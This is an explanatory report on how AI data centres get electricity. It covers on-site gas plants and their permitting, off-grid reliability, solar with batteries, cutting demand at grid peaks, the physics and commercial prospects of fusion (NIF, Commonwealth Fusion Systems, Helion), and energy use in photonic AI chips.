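Under federal rules, most gas plants that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year face a full review, which can add years to a project. Regulators calculate this as if the plant ran at full capacity all year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls, emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times as much.

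Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a 1.3 GW site for OpenAI, shows how permitting can delay a project's power supply. In November 2025 its developer applied to build two separate fleets of gas turbines. The larger one could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer promised to run it so that emissions stayed at 248.9 tons. State officials decided they could not enforce a limit so close to the regulatory threshold, and the developer lowered it to 245. About 7,155 public comments followed, and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer switched from turbines to fuel cells, which should emit only about 37 tons. The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process in August, and on 1 September refused to let it resume.

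The fuel cells also need gas. The pipeline to the site was due in mid-August 2026 but still had no approved route then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. OpenAI had committed well over $100 billion to this site and another in Texas, so lack of money was hardly the obstacle.

Permitting can be much faster elsewhere. A Texas developer paid a $900 fee and got a permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after the state received the application. Texas regulators also make it relatively easy to build a pipeline within the state, which helps explain why so much on-site generation is going there. But because the permit is so cheap and quick to get, it is little evidence that the developer has a customer, equipment or gas.

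### Keeping an isolated plant running

The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, so an average customer loses it for about six hours a year. Thousands of power plants on the grid back each other up, but a data centre off the grid has to provide its own spare capacity. Pandey and colleagues give this as the main reason on-site power usually costs much more than grid power.

In one example, a 200 MW data centre has 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of full power. If one fails, the other 22 speed up slightly to cover for it, still leaving three spares for maintenance. A real site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. Most of the excess covers cooling on the hottest days, and spare engines account for another 10 to 17%.

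AI training is also hard to power because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At Colossus 1, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth it. Sudden drops in demand also raise pollution, since modern turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half power. Fuel cells need fast-acting storage as well. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which store a little electricity and release it very quickly. The largest existing installation has 58 MW.

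Some owners have instead accepted more downtime than was traditional for data centres. According to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, the strictest common standard allows 26 minutes of downtime a year and costs twice as much as the next one down, which allows 1.6 hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of the AI data centres Meta builds for itself are designed for only 99% availability, or about 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. Leaving out the generators saves roughly $1 billion per gigawatt.

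That saving makes sense for training, which can stop and resume from its last saved state. It is harder to justify for a company that sells inference. If a gigawatt really earned $100 billion a year, 88 hours offline would lose about $1 billion in sales, about as much as the generators cost. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say customers now tolerate more downtime for inference too, but partly because they "have nowhere to go".

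### Gas prices and carbon emissions

An owner who burns gas on site risks higher gas prices. A small turbine uses roughly 11,000 British thermal units (BTU) of gas per kilowatt-hour, judging by the efficiencies that Pandey and colleagues give. If gas rose by $1 per million BTU, a 1 GW site would pay about $96 million more a year, or 0.8% of the $11.6 billion total in the earlier example. A $5 rise would add about 4%.

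The 2026 war in Iran caused a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry the Gulf's oil and gas. Josh You of Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis could slow data centre construction and interrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the growth of computing. Expensive oil also encourages drilling in the United States, where oil wells produce gas as a by-product, and this extra gas helps on-site power plants there. Countries that import their gas by ship do not have this protection.

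Carbon dioxide is a more lasting objection. A gigawatt of gas generation running all year emits about 3 million tonnes with fuel cells and 5 million with small turbines. Data centres of all kinds still cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to the 2025 IEA estimate that Ostrovsky cites. But the share of their electricity from nonrenewable sources has risen from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the American grid as a whole. Being able to afford gas plants does not reduce the harm from their emissions, because most of it falls on other people.

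### Solar with batteries

Solar farms need no gas and no air permit for combustion. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* reports that former energy officials from both American parties favour solar with batteries because factories can mass-produce the equipment and crews can install it quickly. One of them, Neil Chatterjee, who served in Donald Trump's first administration, thinks some gas will also be necessary.

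A group that included researchers from Stripe, Anthropic and Tesla estimated in 2024 that a large off-grid solar site could be running in about two years, according to a passage quoted by the forum user Shadow@lemmy.ca. The group allowed one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, so two years is the fast case and the project could take four.

The difficulty with solar power is the amount of equipment it needs. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a steady demand of 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels. Supplying the site through 16 hours of darkness and weak sun takes 16 GWh of batteries, and a heavily clouded day could require up to 24 GWh more. The last few percent of reliability are by far the most expensive, so most owners would probably keep some generators or a grid connection for bad weather.

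The best working example is much smaller. Since June 2025 the data centre company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a site in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as a backup. That would meet Meta's 99% target, but 16 GWh is about 250 times as much storage as the Sparks site has. An off-grid site without engines or turbines also needs extra equipment to trip its circuit breakers safely, because solar panels and batteries can't deliver the large surge of current that normally trips them.

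Batteries can be useful even to a data centre that stays on the grid. In Texas, so many solar farms now produce at midday that in 2025 power at 1 p.m. was worth only 38.7% as much as power in the most expensive hour of the day, down from 92.9% in 2020, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. A data centre could charge its batteries at midday and draw less from the grid in the evening.

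### Cutting demand at grid peaks

The cheapest workaround is to use the grid's idle capacity, which needs no new power plants. Dean Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this capacity could serve many more data centres if they used less electricity during the few hours of peak demand. The main evidence is a study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, which estimated that the United States could connect 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, equal to switching off completely for 22 hours. The average interruption would last 1.7 hours. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the study's higher estimate of roughly 100 GW, which assumes that the new users give up 0.5%, and says this would require no new generation or transmission.

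For the 1 GW site in the earlier example, leaving the hardware idle for 22 hours a year would waste about $28 million of capital cost, compared with $930 million for each month that the site opens late. A data centre can reduce its use of grid power by pausing training, slowing its responses, sending work to another region or running on batteries. On cost alone, almost any owner facing a long wait should accept these interruptions in order to open sooner.

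The obstacles are the rules and a lack of trust. Grid operators have to be sure that the data centre will cut its demand on the worst day of the year, and an average of 1.7 hours does little to reassure them if a long cold spell brings many interruptions in one week. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* says that no framework rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory problems to slow it.

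Texas has gone further than most places. Since July 2026, its rules have let a data centre connect at its full size if it allows the grid operator to reduce its power use when lines are overloaded. Alternatively, a 1,000 MW site can promise never to draw more than, say, 100 MW from the grid and to generate the rest itself. If data centres keep those promises through a hard winter, other grid operators will have a good reason to copy the rules.

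### How much power money can buy

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that behind-the-meter plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Holbrook and colleagues expect such plants to support only about 3 GW of IT power in the United States by the end of 2026, but they count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. If every site needed the same proportion of spare capacity as the one in Shackelford County, 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of IT power.

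Those orders are strong evidence that AI companies will pay for their own power, but weaker evidence of when it will arrive. Some buyers have ordered turbines without having a site for them, and others are reselling machines from failed projects. SemiAnalysis, which produced both forecasts, also sells its data to companies and investors in this market. On-site power will probably keep growing fast, but given Project Jupiter's troubles, a majority share of new capacity by 2028 looks possible but optimistic.

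The buyers can afford the power plants for now. The combined capital spending of five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At $5 billion per gigawatt, power plants for 20 GW of data centres would cost $100 billion, about a seventh of the companies' expected 2026 capital spending.

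Supplying enough power would be much harder in the 2030s. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold rise would take them to 500 GW in 2035, when they would use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, argues that AI companies would have to start investing much more in energy now.

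At today's prices, on-site plants for those extra 450 GW would cost about $2.3 trillion, or $450 billion a year from 2030 to 2035. Very successful AI companies might find the money, but they would need plants for 90 GW of data centres every year. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year and Siemens Energy a little over 30 GW by 2028 to 2030, and both sell worldwide. Both also expanded for a boom in American power plants in the early 2000s, and the orders then dried up. So AI companies that want far more turbines in the 2030s will probably have to pay for the factories themselves, years before they know how much power they need.

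## How fusion works and why AI companies are buying it

Backers of fusion power expect it to make energy so abundant that electricity stops limiting AI. The best-known version of this view comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy will both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as machines take over building data centres. In an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he says electricity would do more than anything else to increase computing. He expects natural gas to ease the shortage at first, and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long run. He thinks the world would adopt fusion very fast if it cost a tenth as much as gas, but that adoption might be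 hard if it cost the same.

Electricity now makes up about 5% of the cost of AI. The cost of AI would approach the cost of energy only if chips and buildings became so cheap that electricity made up most of the bill.

Testifying in a lawsuit in May 2026, Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion Energy, a fusion startup in Washington State, GeekWire reported. Financial disclosures in the case put the stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. It is probably worth far more now, because investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026, nearly three times its January 2025 valuation, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*. Altman left Helion's board in March as OpenAI and Helion began to explore working together, but he kept his financial interest, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion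 Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* mentions a figure of 50 GW for 2035, a thousand times the output of Helion's first planned plant. The companies had not yet chosen a site.

### The deuterium-tritium reaction

Atomic nuclei carry positive charge, so they repel each other. If two light nuclei collide fast enough to overcome this repulsion, they can merge and release energy. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen:

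deuterium + tritium → helium nucleus (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

One MeV, or million electronvolts, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The total of 17.6 MeV is tiny, but one gram of fuel contains enough nuclei for about 10²³ reactions, which would release roughly 94 megawatt-hours of heat. If a steam turbine turned 40% of that into electricity, supplying 1 GW for a year would take about 230 kg of fuel. A gas plant would burn more than a million tonnes of gas to supply the same amount. This is why people call fusion nearly limitless, although the reactor may still be expensive.

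The helium nucleus carries 20% of the energy. It is electrically charged, so a magnetic field can hold it inside the fuel, where its collisions keep the fuel hot. The neutron carries the other 80%. It has no charge and flies straight out, so most designs surround the fuel with a thick blanket that absorbs the neutrons and heats up. That heat boils water to drive a turbine.

The blanket also has to make tritium, which is radioactive with a half-life of 12 years and barely exists in nature. Designers put lithium in the blanket because a neutron that strikes a lithium nucleus can produce a tritium nucleus. This reaction also releases energy, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021) estimate in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that it raises a plant's total heat by about 15%.

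### Density, temperature and confinement time

At fusion temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Most collisions don't cause fusion, and the plasma constantly loses heat. A useful machine has to keep enough fuel hot for long enough that the reactions release more energy than the plasma loses. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions this requires.

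Fusion depends on three quantities. Density (n) is the number of nuclei per cubic metre. Temperature (T) determines how fast the nuclei move, and physicists usually give it in thousands of electronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. Confinement time (τ) measures how well the plasma keeps its heat, and equals the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out.

A plasma ignites when the helium nuclei alone heat it as fast as it cools. Leaving out the energy it radiates as X-rays, the balance for each cubic metre is:

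(n² ÷ 4) × R × 3.5 MeV = 3nT ÷ τ

The left side is the heating. It grows with the square of the density because every nucleus has more partners to hit, and R stands for how readily nuclei fuse at a given temperature. The right side is the heat in the plasma divided by the confinement time. Rearranging gives:

n × T × τ = 12T² ÷ (R × 3.5 MeV)

The right side now depends only on temperature, which is why researchers track the "triple product" of density, temperature and confinement time. When they account for energy lost as X-rays, Wurzel and Hsu find that ignition is easiest at about 14 keV, or 160 million °C, where it requires a triple product of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV-seconds per cubic metre. A plasma needs about a sixth of that to release as much fusion energy as it absorbs from outside.

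Density and confinement time can make up for each other. A magnetic machine typically holds a plasma hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air for around a second, while a laser machine compresses its fuel to enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. Neither can make up for a low temperature, because nuclei that move too slowly hardly fuse. A company can therefore announce a record temperature, or even a record triple product, and still be far from producing useful energy.

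### Why a gain above 1 is not a power plant

Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. It leaves out the electricity lost in making the heating beams and the heat lost in generating electricity, so a Q above 1, which news reports often call "net energy", doesn't necessarily mean a net gain in electricity.

Suppose a plant delivers 50 MW of heating to its plasma with equipment that is 50% efficient, so the equipment draws 100 MW of electricity. The fusion energy and the 50 MW put into the plasma both end up as heat, which the plant can collect, and a steam turbine converts 40% of the total into electricity.

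| Q | Fusion power (MW) | Total heat (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Left after heating the plasma (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 4 | 200 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 500 | 550 | 220 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 420 | 320 |

In general, a plant breaks even when:

conversion efficiency × heating efficiency × (Q + 1) = 1

With efficiencies of 40% and 50%, Q + 1 must be 5 for the plant to break even, so Q must be 4. The plant also has to run its magnets, refrigerators and pumps. If these took another 40 MW in the example, the break-even Q would rise from 4 to 6, and a plant with a Q of 10 would have 80 MW left to sell.

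A plant that only breaks even would earn nothing, so owners need a much higher gain (Q). Wurzel and Hsu suggest a Q of at least 20 for machines that use magnets and at least 100 for those that use lasers, because lasers waste more of their electricity. The exact figure depends on the plant's cost and the price of its electricity.

### Laser fusion and the National Ignition Facility

The only machine that has exceeded a Q of 1 is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can that holds a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The can fills with X-rays, which blast away the capsule's outer layer and drive the fuel inwards. The centre gets hot enough to fuse, and the reaction spreads through the surrounding fuel before it blows apart.

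*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that NIF first passed Q = 1 in December 2022, with a gain of 1.5, and that eight shots had done so by the spring of 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that 2.08 MJ of laser energy released 8.6 MJ of fusion energy on 7 April 2025, a Q of 4.13 and still the record as of March 2026.

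Charging NIF's lasers takes roughly 300 MJ of electricity, by the usual estimate. NIF has no turbine, but one that converted 40% of the heat from the record shot would have generated 4.3 MJ, or about 1.4% of the electricity used. The shot fell this far short despite exceeding the break-even Q of 4 from the earlier example, because NIF's lasers turn less than 1% of their electricity into light on the target. With lasers like these, a plant would need a Q of about 360 to break even.

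This is a harsh test, since NIF's builders did not design it to save electricity. It mainly supports research for the American nuclear weapons stockpile, and NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of that stockpile, has approved an upgrade to raise NIF's laser energy for the same purpose. Wurzel and Hsu assume that a power plant's lasers would be about 10% efficient, which lowers the break-even Q to 24. NIF's gain nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so a further sixfold increase is at least imaginable.

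A 1 GW laser plant would also have to hit about 16 targets every second. This assumes a Q of 100 and 2 MJ pulses from 10% efficient lasers, which would leave about 61 MJ of electricity to sell from each shot. NIF's record shot repeated a target design that had earlier released only 5 MJ, and the laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. A plant would need that quality more than a million times a day. Even at NIF's much slower pace, growing damage to the optics forced the operators to limit the laser energy temporarily, according to Brunton (2026) in *National Ignition Facility Update*.

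### Tokamaks with stronger magnets

A tokamak holds its plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, and because these lines loop around the doughnut, the particles mostly stay away from the walls. The tokamak is the most thoroughly studied design for a fusion power plant, but none has reached a Q of 1. The Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain achieved 0.33 in 2021 and 0.37 in 2023. Its operators weren't trying to set a record in those experiments, but JET's best result, from 1997, was also below 1.

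Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, wants to get past 1 with stronger magnets. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A magnetic field pushes on the plasma with a pressure that grows with the square of the field strength.
2. A tokamak becomes unstable if the plasma's own pressure exceeds a few percent of the magnetic pressure. The highest plasma pressure it can hold therefore also grows with the square of the field.
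3. At temperatures of roughly 10 to 20 keV, the fusion power from each cubic metre grows with about the square of the plasma pressure.
4. Fusion power therefore grows with the fourth power of the field.

Doubling the magnetic field gives about 16 times as much fusion power from a machine of the same size, or the same power from a much smaller one. But it also quadruples the forces on the magnets, because those forces grow with the square of the field.

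CFS makes its magnets from high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance in magnetic fields too strong for older superconductors. Data Center Frontier's *Fusion Energy Moves Toward Reality* says these magnets can exceed 20 tesla. The field is weaker in the middle of the plasma, where SPARC, the company's demonstration machine, will have up to 12.2 tesla. ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, will have 5.3 tesla there. If the plasma pressure were the same fraction of the magnetic pressure in both machines, SPARC would produce about 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre.

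The magnets are the best-tested part of the plan. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports successful tests in 2021 of a large prototype of the steady magnets that ring the plasma, and in 2024 of the pulsed kind. By August 2026 CFS had tested 13 production magnets, and one of its engineers said they performed almost identically. Shankland works for CFS, so this is the company's own account, but it is still good evidence that CFS can manufacture the magnets, which reviewers of the early design had considered the main risk.

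SPARC has not run yet, so its plasma performance is still a projection. For the centre of the plasma, Wurzel and Hsu list a projected density of 4 × 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 0.77 seconds. The triple product would be about 6 × 10²¹, roughly eight times the tokamak record, which an American machine called TFTR set in the 1990s. This is above the ignition threshold given earlier, but SPARC would not ignite, because its plasma is cooler and thinner away from the centre. The outward pressure of the central plasma would be about 27 atmospheres, less than 5% of the roughly 580 atmospheres that a 12.2-tesla field exerts, so the projection doesn't depend on an unusually stable plasma.

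CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of its design and still pass 1. According to Shankland, the operators could pass 1 either by running the magnets at full field with the plasma in a less demanding state, or by using a weaker field with the plasma in a state that holds heat better at its edge. CFS also draws on decades of research with other tokamaks, especially MIT's Alcator C-Mod. Graziano (2026) writes in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* that a record C-Mod set in 2016 helped shape the company's direction. On this evidence, SPARC is more likely than not to pass Q = 1 eventually, though a Q of 10 is much less certain.

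ARC, a 400 MW power plant planned for Chesterfield County, Virginia, is meant to generate electricity, which SPARC will not do. In June 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* and said they validated ARC's physics. Reviewers can check the calculations, but nobody can measure how a plasma like ARC's behaves until SPARC runs.

### Helion's pulsed machine

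Helion takes a very different approach, without a steady plasma or a steam turbine. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes one pulse:

1. Magnets form a ring of plasma, rather like a smoke ring, at each end of a long tube. Electric currents in each ring create a magnetic field that helps hold it together.
2. More magnets drive the two rings towards each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. They collide and merge in the middle, which heats them.
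3. A stronger magnetic field squeezes the merged plasma until it is hot and dense enough to fuse.
4. The plasma expands and pushes back against the field. This drives an electric current through the surrounding coils, which recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse.

The whole sequence takes less than a thousandth of a second, and a power plant would repeat it continually. The main attraction is the fourth step, where Helion says it can recover electricity with over 95% efficiency, compared with about 40% for a steam turbine. If the plant recovers most of the energy put into each pulse, fusion has to replace much less. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that with 95% recovery and 90% efficient heating, a plant could produce net electricity at a Q of only 0.5. Helion's head of research, Anthony Pancotti, says in the Communications of the ACM article *AI Datacenters Need Nuclear Fusion* that a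 viable machine needs a gain of two or three.

This advantage depends heavily on the recovery rate. The capacitors of Polaris, Helion's latest prototype, can deliver 50 MJ per pulse. If a pulse used all of that and the machine recovered 95% of the input and fusion energy, fusion would have to release about 2.6 MJ to break even. At 85% recovery, it would have to release 8.8 MJ, slightly more than NIF's record shot. Helion estimates from its own models that it can turn more than 85% of the plasma's energy into useful electricity.

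#### Helium-3 and the remaining neutrons

The coils can recover energy only from charged particles. With deuterium and tritium, 80% of the fusion energy would escape with the neutrons, so Helion eventually wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a rare form of helium:

deuterium + helium-3 → helium nucleus (3.6 MeV) + proton (14.7 MeV)

Both products of the deuterium-helium-3 reaction carry charge. Helion's approach still produces neutrons, although *Communications of the ACM* calls it "aneutronic" (neutron-free), because deuterium nuclei also fuse with each other. About half of these deuterium-deuterium reactions produce a helium-3 nucleus and a 2.45 MeV neutron, and Helion plans to get its helium-3 from them. The other half produce tritium, which slowly decays into helium-3 but can fuse with deuterium first and release a 14.1 MeV neutron.

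The neutrons' share of the energy therefore depends on what happens to the tritium. If Helion burned all the helium-3 from these reactions and removed the tritium before it could fuse, neutrons would carry about 10% of the energy. If all the tritium fused too, they would carry about 38%. Both figures are far below 80%, but the machine would still need shielding.

Helium-3 is also much harder to fuse. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that the lowest triple product at which fusion releases as much energy as the plasma absorbs is nearly 50 times that for deuterium and tritium, at a temperature above 700 million °C. They assume that nuclei and electrons are equally hot. Helion hopes to avoid this requirement by keeping the nuclei much hotter than the electrons, which would reduce the energy it has to put in. *Scientific American* reports a required temperature of only about 200 million °C.

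#### What Helion has shown

In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had reached 150 million °C, up from 100 million in its previous prototype. *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026) reports this as a record. Helion also said that Polaris was the first privately developed machine to demonstrate fusion with deuterium and tritium. The temperature is close to ideal for that fuel. But a plasma that hot may still be too thin, or cool too quickly, to produce net electricity, and Helion had published no result showing that Polaris had done so. The company had once expected to produce net electricity by 2024 with an earlier machine.

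Outside scientists can't easily judge how close Polaris is, because Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on its plasma. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers direct recovery a real advantage if it works, but says that without more data "it is hard to fully assess where they're headed."

John Slough, a physicist who helped start Helion and later split with it, thinks that colliding and squeezing the rings so violently makes them unstable, and that they will lose their magnetic field before enough fuel fuses. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, answers that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities have no time to grow in such a short pulse. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and colleagues dispute the temperature difference between nuclei and electrons. In their analysis,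 collisions pass heat from the nuclei to the electrons, which makes the requirements much harder to meet than Helion's paper suggests. Helion replies that the nuclei need to stay hotter only until the pulse ends.

Both replies depend on speed, and others could test them if Helion published how density, temperature and magnetic field change during a pulse. Until it does, there is much less public evidence for Helion's machine than for SPARC's design, even though Helion has a working prototype and SPARC has not yet run.

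### What the buyers have signed

Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from Helion's first power plant, Orion, which is under construction in Malaga, Washington, near Microsoft's data centres. Orion is supposed to supply 50 MW after a ramp-up period. The agreement originally set a start date of 2028, but Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported in September that the company was hedging on its timeline.

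CFS has sold all 400 MW of ARC's output before building the plant. Google agreed to buy 200 MW in June 2025, and in September the Italian energy company Eni signed a contract worth more than $1 billion for power from the same plant.

These contracts are power purchase agreements. In an ordinary agreement, the buyer promises to take a certain amount of electricity at an agreed price once the plant is running, but doesn't pay for construction or for electricity that is never delivered. The publicly known terms of the fusion contracts fit this pattern. Helion faces financial penalties if it fails to deliver. CFS will finance, own and operate ARC itself, so its investors would lose their money if the plant didn't work. They still put in another $1 billion in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

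The buyer's main risk is having to find other electricity at short notice, perhaps at a higher price. This risk is small for Microsoft because its agreement runs through Constellation Energy, a large power company that could supply electricity from elsewhere if Orion is late. Microsoft's data centres can also draw on the grid in the meantime. A buyer that has fixed a price could also overpay if other electricity becomes cheaper. Google and Eni have more at stake because they own shares in CFS that could lose most of their value if ARC failed.

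In return, the buyers get an early claim on a source that could run day and night without emitting carbon dioxide. Their promises also help the fusion companies raise money by showing investors that there is demand. Google's head of advanced energy, Michael Terrell, calls its agreement a "longer-term bet". The bet costs little, so a company could sensibly make it while thinking that the plant will probably be late. The contracts therefore show that technology companies want fusion power, but they are very weak evidence of when it will arrive.

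The amounts of power are also small for companies of this size. Microsoft's 50 MW and Google's 200 MW together come to about a quarter of the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Neither company has to slow its data centre construction if fusion fails. A failure would matter more to OpenAI if it signed a contract for the reported 50 GW and built data centres that depended on it.

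## How photonic chips work and why they might save energy

Developers of photonic processors want to reduce the electricity AI needs, rather than add to the supply as fusion would. They project that light could do AI's main arithmetic with a tenth or even a hundredth of the energy that electronic chips need. Published measurements from machines that run ordinary AI models don't yet show such a saving.

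### Why AI is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has a grid of numbers called weights, whose values come from training. To get each output, the layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a tiny layer receives the inputs 3 and 2:

first output = 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5

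second output = 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0 = 0.75

The four weights form a 2 × 2 matrix, and this procedure is matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 17 million multiplications, and nearly as many additions, for each list it processes. According to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, such operations underlie nearly all layers of modern networks and are the largest contributor to their energy use.

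Between these multiplications, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Light is poorly suited to this step because beams normally pass through each other without interacting. Most photonic processors therefore multiply with light and do the rest with electronics.

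### How light multiplies and adds

The simplest way to multiply with light uses brightness. One modulator, a kind of very fast dimmer, sets the brightness of a beam to represent an input. A second modulator represents the weight by the fraction of that light it lets through. If the first passes 60% of the light and the second passes 50%, then 30% gets through both, just as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A detector produces a current in proportion to the total light that hits it, so sending several beams to one detector adds up their products. Brightness can't be negative, so some machines handle negative weights separately and subtract the results.

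An interferometer can do the same job as the second modulator. It splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive out of step cancel. In a common design, the fraction of light that leaves through one exit is:

cos²(phase difference ÷ 2)

With no phase difference, all the light leaves that way. At 90° half of it does, and at 180° none does.

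A mesh of interferometers can carry out a whole matrix multiplication. Any matrix breaks down into two steps that mix the channels without losing light, with a step in between that scales each channel separately. As Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues (2026), in *Metadevices that compute*, explain, beam splitters and phase shifters can do the mixing, and attenuators can do the scaling. A group at MIT described such a chip in 2017 and taught it to recognise spoken vowels, which revived interest in the whole field, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?*

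Homodyne processors encode both the inputs and the weights as light waves. If the waves have amplitudes a and b, a splitter can produce their sum and their difference. Detectors measure brightness, which is the square of the amplitude, and subtracting one reading from the other leaves the product:

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

The detectors can collect charge over many time steps, so the products add up before anything needs to be read out.

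Other designs use tiny rings that trap particular colours of light, or materials that store a weight without using power. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rings are compact but sensitive to temperature, and that the materials switch slowly and wear out.

In all these designs, the multiplication happens as light passes through the array, without any transistors switching. Several colours of light can share the same path. Most of the energy goes into making the light, controlling the optical parts, and converting digital numbers into analogue signals and back.

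### Why bigger arrays should use less energy per calculation

The main argument for photonic computing is about those conversions. An N × N array takes in N numbers and gives out N numbers, so it needs 2N conversions. But it does N² multiplications, one for each weight. If each conversion uses energy E, then:

converter energy per multiplication = 2N × E ÷ N² = 2E ÷ N

Doubling the width of the array therefore halves the converter energy per multiplication.

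If N = 128 and each conversion uses 1 picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule, the 256 conversions use 256 pJ. Spread over 16,384 multiplications, that is about 0.016 pJ each. Chipmakers count a multiplication and its addition as two operations, so if only the converters used energy, the chip could perform 128 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's GB300 performs at most about 3.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, but that figure includes the energy used by everything else on the chip.

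On the same assumptions, even a 4 × 4 array would be more energy-efficient than the GB300, which shows how much the calculation leaves out. It assumes that the weights are already loaded and stay in place for many inputs, and that a conversion takes 1 pJ at any precision. It also counts only the energy used at the edges of the array. If every weight needs its own heater or control circuit, the array has N² of them, and the energy they use per multiplication stays the same as the array grows.

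### Lightmatter's processor

In April 2025 the journal *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors, from the companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Lightmatter's is the more relevant to AI because it runs several standard neural networks. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. It contains four 128 × 128 photonic cores and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power. Its performance per watt is:

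65.5 trillion ÷ 79.6 watts ≈ 0.82 trillion operations per joule

The speed implies that each core completes about 500 million rounds of multiplication a second. At 1 pJ per conversion, the converters for all four cores would draw about half a watt. Real converters may need more energy, but even at 10 pJ they would draw about 5 W, so other components probably use most of the power.

Lightmatter's own description suggests that some of the energy goes to controlling the photonic parts, which are sensitive to temperature. The company uses dedicated circuits to control and stabilise each of the million components, and the number of circuits grows with the number of weights. Lightmatter's researchers say the design could grow to 512 × 512 (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). That would cut the converter energy per multiplication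 to a quarter, but might reduce the total energy per multiplication by much less.

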